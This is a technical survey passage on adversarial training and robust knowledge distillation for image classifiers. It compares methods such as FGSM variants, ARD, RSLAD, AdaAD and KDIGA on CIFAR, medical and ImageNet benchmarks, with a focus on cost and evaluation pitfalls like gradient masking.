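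Training times are only a rough guide to the number of steps, though, because part of each epoch's work does not depend on the attack. *Ignition Phase* (2025), which proposes replacing the first epochs of adversarial training with ordinary ones, gives an extreme case. On a ResNet-50, an ordinary epoch took 19.25 seconds and an epoch with PGD-20 took 123.85 seconds, 6.4 times as long, although it needs 21 times as many passes. If all passes took the same time, each would account for 5.2 seconds per epoch, and the other 14 seconds would go to fixed work such as loading images.

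The strongest fast methods also need more computation per update than plain FGSM. On CIFAR-10, LIET took 31% longer than FGSM and NuAT took 47% longer, but they were still 2.7 and 2.4 times as fast as averaged PGD training.

### How to read the scores

Keeping the best checkpoint can hide a collapse. Plain FGSM training collapsed in all of Pan's runs. In the benchmark, which used the same protocol, it scored 37.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of only 0.30 points, which makes it look weak but stable. That score comes from a checkpoint that was still robust, and its low clean accuracy of 69.17% is typical of a network that stopped learning early.

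The weight average can also hide collapses, but less reliably on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Pan identified nine collapsed CIFAR-100 runs in the benchmark's training curves. In all nine, the average collapsed too, between 1 and 29 epochs after the current weights.

A high standard deviation is a useful warning when only some of the seeds collapse. ELLE averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce these figures. If the two successful runs also scored alike under the other attacks, the published averages imply these scores for the failed run:

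| Attack | Two successful runs | Failed run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-10 | 53% | 47% |
| PGD-20 | 52% | 42% |
| PGD-50 | 52% | 37% |
| AutoAttack | 47% | 3% |

The failed network must have masked its gradients, and the PGD-10 check used to select checkpoints would not have detected this. ELLE's average gap of 15 points between PGD-50 and AutoAttack therefore does not represent its successful runs, where the gap was about 5 points.

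SSAT, Kim and colleagues' step-size search, had a 13-point gap on CIFAR-10. Its standard deviation under AutoAttack was only 1.55 points, so masking seems to affect every run on that dataset. Its gaps of 4 points on CIFAR-100 and 6 on Tiny-ImageNet were no larger than those of averaged PGD training. On these two datasets, SSAT had the highest clean accuracy of all the methods and low robustness under both attacks, so masking is not needed to explain its poor results.

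A drop in accuracy as PGD takes more steps is another warning sign. On CIFAR-100, NuAT scored 25.37% under PGD-10, 21.63% under PGD-50 and 14.41% under AutoAttack. LIET lost only 0.2 points between PGD-10 and PGD-50.

Even among networks without catastrophic overfitting, evaluation with PGD can rank training methods incorrectly. On CIFAR-10, LIET beat averaged PGD training by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trailed it by 0.5 points under AutoAttack.

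### Medical images

The benchmark's three datasets all consist of small everyday photographs. *SORA*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also tested fast methods on two sets of medical images: PathMNIST, which shows stained tissue, and TissueMNIST, which shows kidney cells. The paper's own method, also called SORA, adjusts the attack's step size according to how much the image gradient changes over the previous batch's attack step. These are AutoAttack accuracies for a PreActResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three seeds:

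| Training | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-RS | 1.03% | 0.12% |
| GradAlign | 0.77% | 15.51% |
| NuAT | 10.43% | 9.91% |
| N-FGSM | 1.90% | 48.15% |
| ELLE | 34.60% | 42.67% |
| SORA | 35.54% | 47.06% |
| PGD-2 | 40.84% | 46.75% |
| PGD-10 | 50.70% | 48.56% |

N-FGSM nearly matched PGD-10 training on one dataset but failed on the other, PathMNIST. The best single-step method on PathMNIST was 15 points behind PGD-10 training, a much larger gap than in Pan and Yao's results. Even PGD-2, which uses only one more attack step, did better there than every single-step method.

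Poor settings could explain some of the competing methods' failures. The researchers did limited tuning of these methods on PathMNIST, but found no settings that worked well there without substantially worse performance on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. They did no further tuning for TissueMNIST. SORA used the same settings throughout, which matters because searching for new settings can use up the time that a fast method saves.

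### ImageNet and vision transformers

There is little recent evidence on larger images. *SORA* compares methods on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At 8/255, plain FGSM training scored zero under AutoAttack, N-FGSM 15.52%, AAER 17.18% and SORA 18.56%. SORA's clean accuracy was 57.26%, about eight points above N-FGSM's. Each method was run only once, so the differences in robustness may be due to chance.

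*Defense That Attacks* trained 36 networks on full ImageNet using free training with m = 4 and a budget of 2/255. Seven were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them. One of these, ViT-Base/16, classified 68.31% of clean images correctly and 36.44% under PGD-20. The most robust network, the convolutional EfficientNet-B7, reached 40.84% under the same attack. The transformers were trained with a different optimiser, schedule and image preprocessing, so these figures do not isolate the effect of architecture.

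The study does not compare free training with multi-step training or report AutoAttack scores. Its ResNet-50 reached only 31.49% accuracy under PGD-20, although Shafahi and colleagues had reached 43.4% under PGD-100 with the same budget and number of replays. One possible reason is the smaller attack step, 0.6/255 instead of 2/255. Another is that the researchers used the convolutional networks' loss on clean images, which does not measure robustness, to decide when to stop training.

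*SORA* compares the methods more directly on transformers, but only on small images, because its researchers lacked the computing power for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a ViT-Small reached 21.91% accuracy under AutoAttack with plain FGSM training and 22.21% with PGD-2 training. The other single-step methods scored between 21.5% and 22.2%, except for NuAT at 16.81%. N-FGSM scored the same with and without AAER's penalty, so the attack probably never produced the abnormal examples that trigger the penalty. The image gradient changed very little over the attack step, which supports the researchers' view that transformers are less prone to catastrophic overfitting.

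However, transformers can also collapse. On PathMNIST, the ViT-Small trained with plain FGSM showed the usual pattern, scoring 82.40% under FGSM but 8.15% under PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, SORA reached 25.74% and PGD-2 training reached 43.09%. The CIFAR-10 scores are a poor guide to large transformers, since even ordinary training gave the ViT-Small a clean accuracy of only 72.95%.

Many of the strongest ImageNet networks are trained with multi-step attacks that use only a few steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines four robust networks, including the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-L, all trained with three-step PGD. Three-step PGD takes four passes per update and a single-step attack takes two, so switching could at most halve the computation. The saving would be much larger compared with the PGD-10 training common on CIFAR.

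## How a student learns robustness from a teacher

The main methods of robust distillation differ in which loss the attack maximises and in whether the teacher computes its targets on the clean image or the attacked one. In the formulas below, S(x) and T(x) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for a clean image x, x′ is the attacked image and y is the correct label.

### ARD: matching the teacher's clean outputs

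Ordinary distillation minimises KL(T(x)‖S(x)), which puts no direct constraint on the student's outputs for images close to x. In Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), Goldblum and colleagues replaced the student's input with an attacked image and left the teacher's input clean:

loss = λ · t² · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) + (1 − λ) · cross-entropy(S(x), y)

The temperature t is 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. Each update has three steps:

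1. Start from a random point within the budget and take ten PGD steps of 2/255 that increase the cross-entropy between the student's output and the correct label. This gives x′.
2. Run the teacher forward on the clean image x.
3. Run the student forward and backward on x′ and update its weights.

λ is 1 by default, so the correct label affects only the attack. If λ is below 1, the student must also process the clean image.

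*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that matching a fixed teacher output, as ARD does, gives the same weight updates as adversarial training with soft labels. This is because the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q is Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, and the first sum does not depend on the student. Suppose the teacher gives a clean car image a probability of 0.80 for "car", and the student gives the attacked copy 0.55. At t = 1, the gradient on the student's car logit is 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25. An ordinary label would give 0.55 − 1 = −0.45 and keep pushing the student towards complete certainty.

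Goldblum and colleagues distilled a WideResNet, trained with the multi-step method TRADES, into a MobileNetV2. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Training of the MobileNetV2 | Attack steps | Clean | PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training, no teacher | 10 | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| ARD | 10 | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| ARD | 6 | 83.38% | 48.35% |
| ARD | 4 | 84.28% | 46.49% |

With four attack steps, ARD needed five student passes per update instead of eleven. It nearly matched the robustness of PGD-10 training and was almost four points more accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, ten-step ARD reached 27.64% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 22.80% for PGD training and 28.36% for the WideResNet teacher. The CIFAR-10 lead also held under PGD with 1,000 steps, 49.98% to 46.51%.

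The teacher added no measurable training time, as ARD took 41.06 hours and PGD-10 training took 41.09. The targets depend only on clean images, so they can also be computed in advance, but random cropping and flipping limit the benefit. With the usual four-pixel padding, a CIFAR image has 81 possible crops, or 162 versions including flips. Computing all their targets takes 162 teacher passes per image, not much less than the 200 needed in a 200-epoch run. Precomputing would save time mainly when several students reuse the targets, which would take up only about 0.3 GB for CIFAR-10.

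Goldblum and colleagues also tried three variations on ARD. Attacking the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Adding a KL term for clean images sharply reduced robustness, and computing the teacher's targets on attacked images reduced both clean and robust accuracy. But later methods adopted all three ideas with better results.

### RSLAD: soft labels in the attack as well

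ARD trains on soft labels but attacks with hard ones. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed the hard labels altogether. Their method, Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), chooses the x′ that maximises KL(T(x)‖S(x′)) and then minimises

loss = (1 − λ) · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + λ · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′))

The attack is PGD-10 with steps of 2/255. The temperature is 1, because Zi and colleagues found that robust soft labels made a higher temperature unnecessary. The lower temperature may be one reason the first two variations worked for Zi and colleagues but not for Goldblum and colleagues, who used much higher temperatures.

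With a WideResNet teacher on CIFAR-10, RSLAD brought a ResNet-18 to 51.49% under AutoAttack. ARD reached 49.19% and PGD training 45.83%. On a MobileNetV2, the three scores were 50.17%, 48.34% and 46.32%. Part of the lead over ARD came from training for 300 epochs instead of 200. When Zi and colleagues gave the ResNet-18 300 epochs with each combination of attack and training loss, they obtained these AutoAttack accuracies:

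| Training loss | ARD's attack | RSLAD's attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARD | 49.70% | 50.35% |
| RSLAD | 49.94% | 51.49% |

The two changes together added 1.8 points, about twice the sum of their separate gains. An attack on the soft labels seems to help most when training also uses them.

When Zi and colleagues replaced a robust teacher's outputs with smoothed labels, robust accuracy fell to 47.88%. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a theoretical study, still treats RSLAD as the standard form of robust distillation.

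### IAD: when the teacher is wrong

A robust teacher has learned to resist attacks on itself, but in distillation the attacks target the student. In *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) found that the teacher's accuracy on images altered to fool the student declined as the student trained. They suggest that these images become harder as the student becomes more robust, and that the teacher never encountered such images in its own training.

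Their method, Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD), attacks the cross-entropy with PGD-10, as ARD does, and adds the student's own clean output as a second target. The version based on ARD has this loss:

loss = KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) + (1 − w) · KL(S(x) ‖ S(x′)), with w = T_y(x′)^β

T_y(x′) is the teacher's probability for the correct class on the attacked image. The exponent β is 0.1, so w responds only weakly to the teacher's mistakes. The student's own output has a weight of 0.07 when the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, and only 0.37 when that probability is 0.01. On CIFAR-10, w stays at 1 for the first 60 epochs because the student's own predictions are not yet reliable.

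With a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, IAD reached 48.66% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.05% for ARD. Other tests by Zhu and colleagues suggest that little of this gain comes from relying less on the teacher. When they multiplied the teacher's term by w as well, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.14% to 51.77%. When they instead gave the student's own term a constant weight of 4, PGD-20 accuracy rose to 55.78%, although clean accuracy fell from 82.09% to 77.34%. The student's term is the same penalty that TRADES uses to keep a network's clean and attacked outputs close, and it may help for the same reason. However, much of the gain from the constant weight was specific to PGD. The constant weight added only half a point under an attack that uses differences between logits instead of cross-entropy.

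IAD also took 17% longer per epoch than ARD. When Zi and colleagues adapted IAD to their larger teacher, it scored 49.10% under AutoAttack, no better than ARD's 49.19%.

Other methods correct the teacher with the true label. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, train the student on a weighted average of the label and the teacher's output for the attacked image. Using PGD-7 and a teacher with the same architecture, they raised a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 19.67% to 24.61%. Park and Min (2024), in *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge*, swap the teacher's probabilities for the predicted and true classes whenever it is wrong. If the teacher gives a picture of a car 0.5 for truck, 0.3 for car and 0.2 for frog, the student's target becomes 0.5 for car and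 0.3 for truck. They also skip the attack on images whose clean versions the teacher misclassifies.

### AdaAD: attacking the disagreement

ARD and RSLAD both train the student to give the same output everywhere within the budget. A real teacher's output varies there, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, argue that forcing it to be constant makes the student too smooth and costs clean accuracy. Their method, AdaAD, looks for the image on which the two networks disagree most. It chooses the x′ that maximises KL(T(x′)‖S(x′)) and minimises

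loss = (1 − λ) · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + λ · KL(T(x′) ‖ S(x′))

A small example shows how the three attacks can choose different images. Suppose there are two classes, the teacher gives the clean image 0.80 for the correct class, and the attack can reach three points:

| Point | Teacher, correct class | Student, correct class | Cross-entropy (ARD) | KL from the teacher's clean output (RSLAD) | KL from the teacher's output at the same point (AdaAD) |
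| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | **0.598** | 0.138 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.092 | **0.149** |
| C | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.020 | **0.298** | 0.002 |

ARD chooses A, where the student is least confident in the correct class, and trains it towards 0.80. RSLAD chooses C and lowers the student's confidence to 0.80, although the teacher is as confident as the student there. AdaAD chooses B, where the student is much less confident than the teacher, and raises the student's target to 0.85.

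The student doesn't have to misclassify AdaAD's attacked images, so Huang and colleagues could search further from the original image than usual, which they say improves robustness. They report 54.23% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The disadvantage is that the target now moves with the image. Let p = T(x′) and q = S(x′). The gradient that each attack step needs is

∇KL = Σᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) · ∇pᵢ − Σᵢ (pᵢ/qᵢ) · ∇qᵢ

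where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. In RSLAD, p comes from the clean image and does not change during the attack, so the first sum is zero and the attack only needs to differentiate through the student. In AdaAD the first sum remains, and computing ∇pᵢ requires a backward pass through the teacher at every step.

With a large teacher, these passes account for most of the computation. By Goldblum and colleagues' figures, a WideResNet needs about 12 times as many operations as a ResNet-18. Suppose a backward pass to the pixels takes as many operations as a forward pass, and one that also computes weight gradients takes twice as many. Then an AdaAD update needs nearly eight times as many operations as an RSLAD update.

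*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) removes most of the extra computation. Its method computes the gradient of the teacher's correct-class logit once, on the clean image, and uses it to estimate how that logit changes during the attack. This made the attack nearly four times as fast as AdaAD's, and the resulting robustness was comparable.

### CIARD and CARD: updating the teacher

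All the methods above keep the teacher fixed. *CIARD* (2025) updates it during distillation and uses two teachers, one trained normally and one adversarially. The student matches the normal teacher on clean images and the robust teacher on attacked ones. An extra term rewards the student for differing from the normal teacher on attacked images, since that teacher is easy to fool. Training gradually shifts weight towards whichever of the two matching terms has had the smaller drop in loss.

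After epoch 50, CIARD also trains the robust teacher on the adversarial images already generated to attack the student, using the correct labels. This addresses the decline that Zhu and colleagues observed, and it needs no second attack. With a WideResNet as the robust teacher, an epoch took 141 seconds instead of 111.

CIARD's strength is clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its ResNet-18 correctly classified 88.87% of clean images and 48.88% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.99% and 50.98% for RSLAD. *CIARD* ranks methods by the average of the two scores, which puts its own method ahead, but RSLAD is the better choice if robustness matters more.

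CARD, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, updates the teacher between two rounds of distillation:

1. Distil the student with an existing method such as AdaAD, then freeze it.
2. Train the teacher for 20 epochs on the student's outputs.
3. Freeze the teacher and continue training the same student for 30 epochs with the original method.

The second stage uses two ten-step searches, both with steps of 2/255. The first changes the image to lower the student's loss on the correct label, which gives a better student output x_inv for the teacher to match on the clean image. The second looks for an attacked image x_adv on which the teacher's output differs most from the student's clean output. The teacher then minimises

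loss = KL(S(x) ‖ T(x_adv)) + λ · KL(S(x_inv) ‖ T(x))

Learning from a weaker student could make the teacher worse. Li and colleagues prove a condition under which the teacher still predicts the correct class. Let m be the student's probability for the correct class minus its highest other probability. If m is positive and the KL divergence from the student's output to the teacher's is below m²/2, the teacher's prediction is also correct. The condition does not apply to inputs the student misclassifies. If the student gives an image of a car probabilities of 0.6 for car, 0.3 for truck and 0.1 for frog, m is 0.3, so the divergence must be below 0.045.

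### CGARD: separate images for teacher and student

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, return to a fixed teacher but give each network its own altered image. Their method, CGARD, searches for a student image x_S and a teacher image x_T on which the two networks' outputs differ most. The teacher's loss on x_T must not exceed its loss on the clean image. If a step breaks this rule, x_T returns to the clean image. The search takes ten steps of 2/255 and differentiates through both networks. The student then minimises

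loss = 0.3 · KL(T(x_T) ‖ S(x_S)) + 0.7 · KL(T(x_S) ‖ S(x_S))

The second term is the same as AdaAD's except in how the attack chooses the image. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with either term alone reached about 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and one trained with both reached 52.46%. Choosing x_T first and then searching for x_S gave 51.01%, but clean accuracy was 1.3 points higher.

### Passes per update

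The following counts are for ten attack steps, with the teacher's forward and backward runs listed separately.

| Method | Student passes | Teacher forward | Teacher backward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-10 training | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| ARD, λ = 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| RSLAD | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| IAD | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| AdaAD | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| CIARD, up to epoch 50 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| CIARD, after epoch 50 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
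| CARD, teacher's training | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| CGARD | 11 | at least 13 | 10 |

AdaAD runs the teacher forward and backward in each of the ten attack steps, and forward twice more for the training targets. CARD's teacher training also takes two forward runs of the student, and CARD's other two stages take as much compute per update as the method they use. CGARD's count is correct only if the forward run that checks the teacher's loss also supplies the next gradient.

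### Robustness under the same tests

Li and colleagues retrained the earlier methods for both of their 2026 papers, using a WideResNet teacher that scored 54.33% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 29.19% on CIFAR-100. The last row adds IGDM, a technique from *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) that also aligns the two networks' gradients. All columns except the first give AutoAttack accuracy:

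| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, clean | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 82.50% | 48.04% | 45.11% | 24.68% | 23.25% |
| ARD | 83.29% | 50.01% | 48.67% | 26.42% | 26.02% |
| IAD | 82.84% | 50.10% | 48.06% | 26.80% | 26.36% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% | 51.49% | 50.28% | 28.00% | 26.94% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% | 52.02% | 49.95% | 27.80% | 25.55% |
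| CGARD | 82.96% | 52.46% | 50.86% | 28.49% | 27.66% |
| CARD with AdaAD | 84.45% | 52.22% | 50.02% | 28.19% | 26.40% |
| CARD with AdaAD and IGDM | 84.06% | 53.10% | 50.37% | 29.00% | 27.74% |

RSLAD was more robust than AdaAD in three of the four settings, although it never differentiates through the teacher. AdaAD had higher clean accuracy in all four, which fits Huang and colleagues' argument about smoothness. AdaAD's extra computation did not make it more robust than RSLAD with a MobileNetV2 student, where the teacher's passes require the most computation relative to the student's.

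CARD improved AdaAD's AutoAttack accuracy in every setting, by 0.07 to 0.85 points. A second cycle of teacher and student training added only 0.12 points for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100. CGARD beat the best earlier method in the table by 0.44 to 0.72 points. These gains are small compared with the three to five points that RSLAD added to PGD training, using one forward pass of the teacher per update.

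## Which teachers pass on their robustness

ARD and its successors attack the student in every update. Without the attack, each update takes about as much computation as ordinary training plus one forward pass of the teacher, but the student's robustness then depends heavily on the teacher.

### Distillation on clean images

Goldblum and colleagues distilled four robust teachers into a MobileNetV2 using only clean images and the teachers' soft labels:

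| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, PGD-20 | Student, clean | Student, PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, PGD training | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.60% | 21.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, PGD training | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, PGD training | 59.90% | 28.36% | 25.54% | 1.30% |

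The least robust CIFAR-10 teacher produced the most robust student. In the third row, the student's clean accuracy was eight points higher than its teacher's, so it must have used information in the images that the teacher ignored. Attacks can often change such information easily, which may help explain the failure. On CIFAR-100, giving the true label a weight of just 5% raised the student's clean accuracy to 75.94% and left its robust accuracy at 0.02%.

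A normally trained teacher passes on no robustness, probably because it relies partly on non-robust features, patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Its soft labels on clean images reflect those features, and clean-image distillation does not discourage the student from using them too. A robust teacher's soft labels reflect more robust features. A student that reproduces those labels may learn the same features, but it could also learn others that fit the labels equally well.

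When the student is attacked during training, its robustness comes from the attacks, and a normal teacher mainly improves clean accuracy. Maroto and colleagues mixed such a teacher's outputs with the true labels during PGD-7 training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose from 84.22% to 86.28%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 46.99% to 44.63%.

### Defensive distillation

An older method seemed to produce a robust student from a teacher that was not robust. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) gave the student the same architecture as the teacher. They trained both networks at the same high softmax temperature, using the teacher's soft labels to train the student, and set the student's temperature back to 1 after training. On MNIST, an attack that alters a few pixels succeeded 95.89%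 of the time against an ordinary network and 0.45% of the time against the distilled one. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%.

Defensive distillation also appeared to stop single-step attacks. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that FGSM's success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to below 1.5% at a temperature of 100.

The apparent robustness came from gradient masking. Training at temperature t divides the logits by t, so the network learns logits about t times as large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. When the temperature is set back to 1, logits this large make the gradient round to zero, as in the earlier example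 with logits multiplied by 100.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by t before computing the gradient and made two smaller changes to the pixel attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, compared with 86% for an undistilled network. Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced attacks that broke the defence every time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Dividing the logits did not make FGSM effective again, and they could not explain why. As with a network after catastrophic overfitting, the failure of a single-step attack did not show that the network was robust.

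### Matching the teacher's input gradients

Matching outputs on a clean image makes the student's loss equal to the teacher's there, but the two losses can still rise at different rates as the image changes. Suppose there are two classes, an attack can change one pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, and both networks have a loss of 0.20 on the clean image. If the teacher's loss rises by 0.02 per level and the student's by 0.10, a change of 8 levels raises them to 0.36 and 1.00. With two classes, a loss above log 2 = 0.69 means a wrong answer, so only the student misclassifies the attacked image. Ordinary distillation cannot correct this because the two networks already agree on the clean image.

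Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, added a term for the difference in slope. Their method, KDIGA (knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment), minimises

loss = λ₁ · CE(S(x), y) + λ₂ · t² · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + λ₃ · ‖∇ₓCE(S(x), y) − ∇ₓCE(T(x), y)‖₂

CE is cross-entropy, and the last term is the length of the difference between the student's and teacher's image gradients. In the example it is 0.08, so training would pull the student's gradient towards the teacher's.

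Shao and colleagues prove that the student is at least as robust as the teacher if the student's loss is exactly zero on every image in the dataset and both networks are linear throughout the region where the teacher is robust. No real network meets the first condition, because a softmax with finite logits never gives a class a probability of exactly 1.

They also prove a bound that needs neither condition. For any permitted change δ, with both losses measured against the correct label y,

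|L_S(x + δ) − L_T(x + δ)| ≤ γ_S + γ_T + L_S(x) + L_T(x) + ε · ‖∇L_S(x) − ∇L_T(x)‖

γ is the largest gap between a network's true loss and its linear approximation within the budget. Matching gradients directly reduces only the last term of the bound. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, γ_S averaged 10.3 after ordinary distillation and 4.9 after KDIGA. With two classes, a loss of 0.69 can already mean an error, so a bound this loose guarantees little. It still shows why local linearity matters for distillation as well as for single-step training.

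A KDIGA update needs no attack. It runs the teacher forward and backward once, computes the student's image gradient, and differentiates that gradient with respect to the student's weights. This last step is the double backpropagation that makes GradAlign slow, but the whole update should still take much less compute than the eleven student passes of ten-step ARD.

These are the CIFAR-10 results for a MobileNetV2 with a TRADES-trained WideResNet as teacher:

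| Training | Clean | PGD-20, 4/255 | PGD-20, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary distillation | 92.56% | 12.55% | 5.97% |
| KDIGA | 93.03% | 30.16% | 17.81% |
| ARD | 91.65% | 49.49% | 20.73% |
| KDIGA with ARD, both networks attacked | 90.67% | 52.58% | 27.50% |

Shao and colleagues' claim that KDIGA and ARD are comparably robust is true only at 8/255 and with their settings. They gave the true label and the teacher equal weight in every method, and they acknowledge that ARD is more robust without the true label. In Goldblum and colleagues' earlier tests, ARD reached 50.42% robust accuracy with its default weights and the same kind of teacher. Clean-image distillation reached 21.69% in those tests, which is also more than KDIGA, although its clean accuracy was much lower. Leaving out the true label may therefore matter more than matching gradients.

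On ImageNet, Shao and colleagues could not get ARD to converge in their setup. With a robust ResNet-50 teacher and a tiny budget of 0.003 on a 0–1 scale (about 0.8/255), a ResNet-18 student scored 1.5% under PGD-40 after ordinary distillation and 37.5% after KDIGA. The teacher scored 59.4%. At a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), the KDIGA student scored 9.2% and the teacher 49.0%. A gradient describes the loss only near the clean image, which may explain why the benefit shrinks as the budget grows.

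A ResNet-18 that learned from a normally trained vision transformer with KDIGA scored 23.7% under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.003, although the teacher scored 0.0%. This is harder to explain as a transfer of robustness. KDIGA's gradient term may have helped by keeping the student's gradients small.

Image gradients can carry useful information, though. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, which introduced IGDM, notes that in adversarially trained networks these gradients tend to resemble features that people recognise.

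Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, also trained the student without attacks, by having it reproduce the output of a robust teacher's second-to-last layer on clean images. With a robust AlexNet already available as the teacher, they trained a ResNet-50 on a restricted version of ImageNet about 18 times as fast as with adversarial training. This ResNet-50 was about 6 points less accurate on clean images and 12 points less accurate on attacked images than one trained adversarially.

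### When a more robust teacher does harm

Attacking the student does not remove the dependence on the teacher. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different published WideResNets as teachers. The numbers in the first column give each teacher's depth and width:

| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's drop from best to last epoch, PGD-20 | Attacks that transfer to the teacher |
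| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 19.9% |
| 70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 67.7% |
| 28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 14.9% |
| 34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 98.1% |

A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.46%, so two of the four teachers, including the most robust, made the student worse. Teacher size does not explain these results, although Zi and colleagues had suggested that a teacher can be too large for its student. The smallest teacher, 28-10, produced the worst student, while the much larger 70-16 worked well.

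The last column gives the share of training images on which an attack computed on the student also affects the teacher. An attack counts as transferring if the teacher's output on the attacked image is at least as close to its output under an attack computed on the teacher as to its output on the clean image. When few attacks transfer, the teacher stays confident on images that fool the student. Its soft labels then put nearly all their probability on one class, much like ordinary labels, and the student shows robust overfitting.

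Lee and Chung's remedy weights each image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked copy. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures the teacher's uncertainty. An image given probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03, so it would count about nine times as much as one given 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which has an entropy of 0.11. With the most robust teacher, the weights raised the student's AutoAttack accuracy from 44.94% with IGDM alone to 50.34%. Switching to a less robust but more suitable teacher helped more, raising accuracy with IGDM to 52.55% without the weights.

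### Images the student cannot learn robustly

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, presented at ICML 2026, Lee and Chung call the lack of transferable attacks a symptom and trace the failure to particular training images. They identified these images for each student architecture as follows:

1. Train 60 networks, using PGD training, TRADES and ARD with four different teachers, with ten random seeds each.
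2. Take each network from the epoch with its highest robust test accuracy, before robust overfitting sets in.
3. Attack every training image with PGD-10 on each network.
4. Call an image unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassify it, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 5,217 of the 50,000 images were unlearnable and 21,899 were learnable. For a MobileNetV2, 8,979 were unlearnable, and for a large WideResNet, only 1,559 were. Most of the images that a small network cannot learn are not mislabelled or meaningless, since a larger network can learn them.

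Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of a ResNet-18's unlearnable images and trained the network with PGD. It still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those images, measured against the random labels, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell almost exactly as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely reduced robust test accuracy. The network had apparently memorised the unlearnable images without learning anything useful from them.

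They also built training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, robust overfitting increased under PGD training and with the 28-10 teacher, but robust test accuracy remained stable with the 34-10 teacher.

### What the theorem assumes and proves

Lee and Chung's theorem describes a much simpler problem with two classes. Each input consists of several patches, one containing a signal that reveals the class and the others containing random noise. The signal is a feature u in most inputs and a different feature v in a few. The student is a two-layer network with limited capacity, represented by weights that cannot respond to v.

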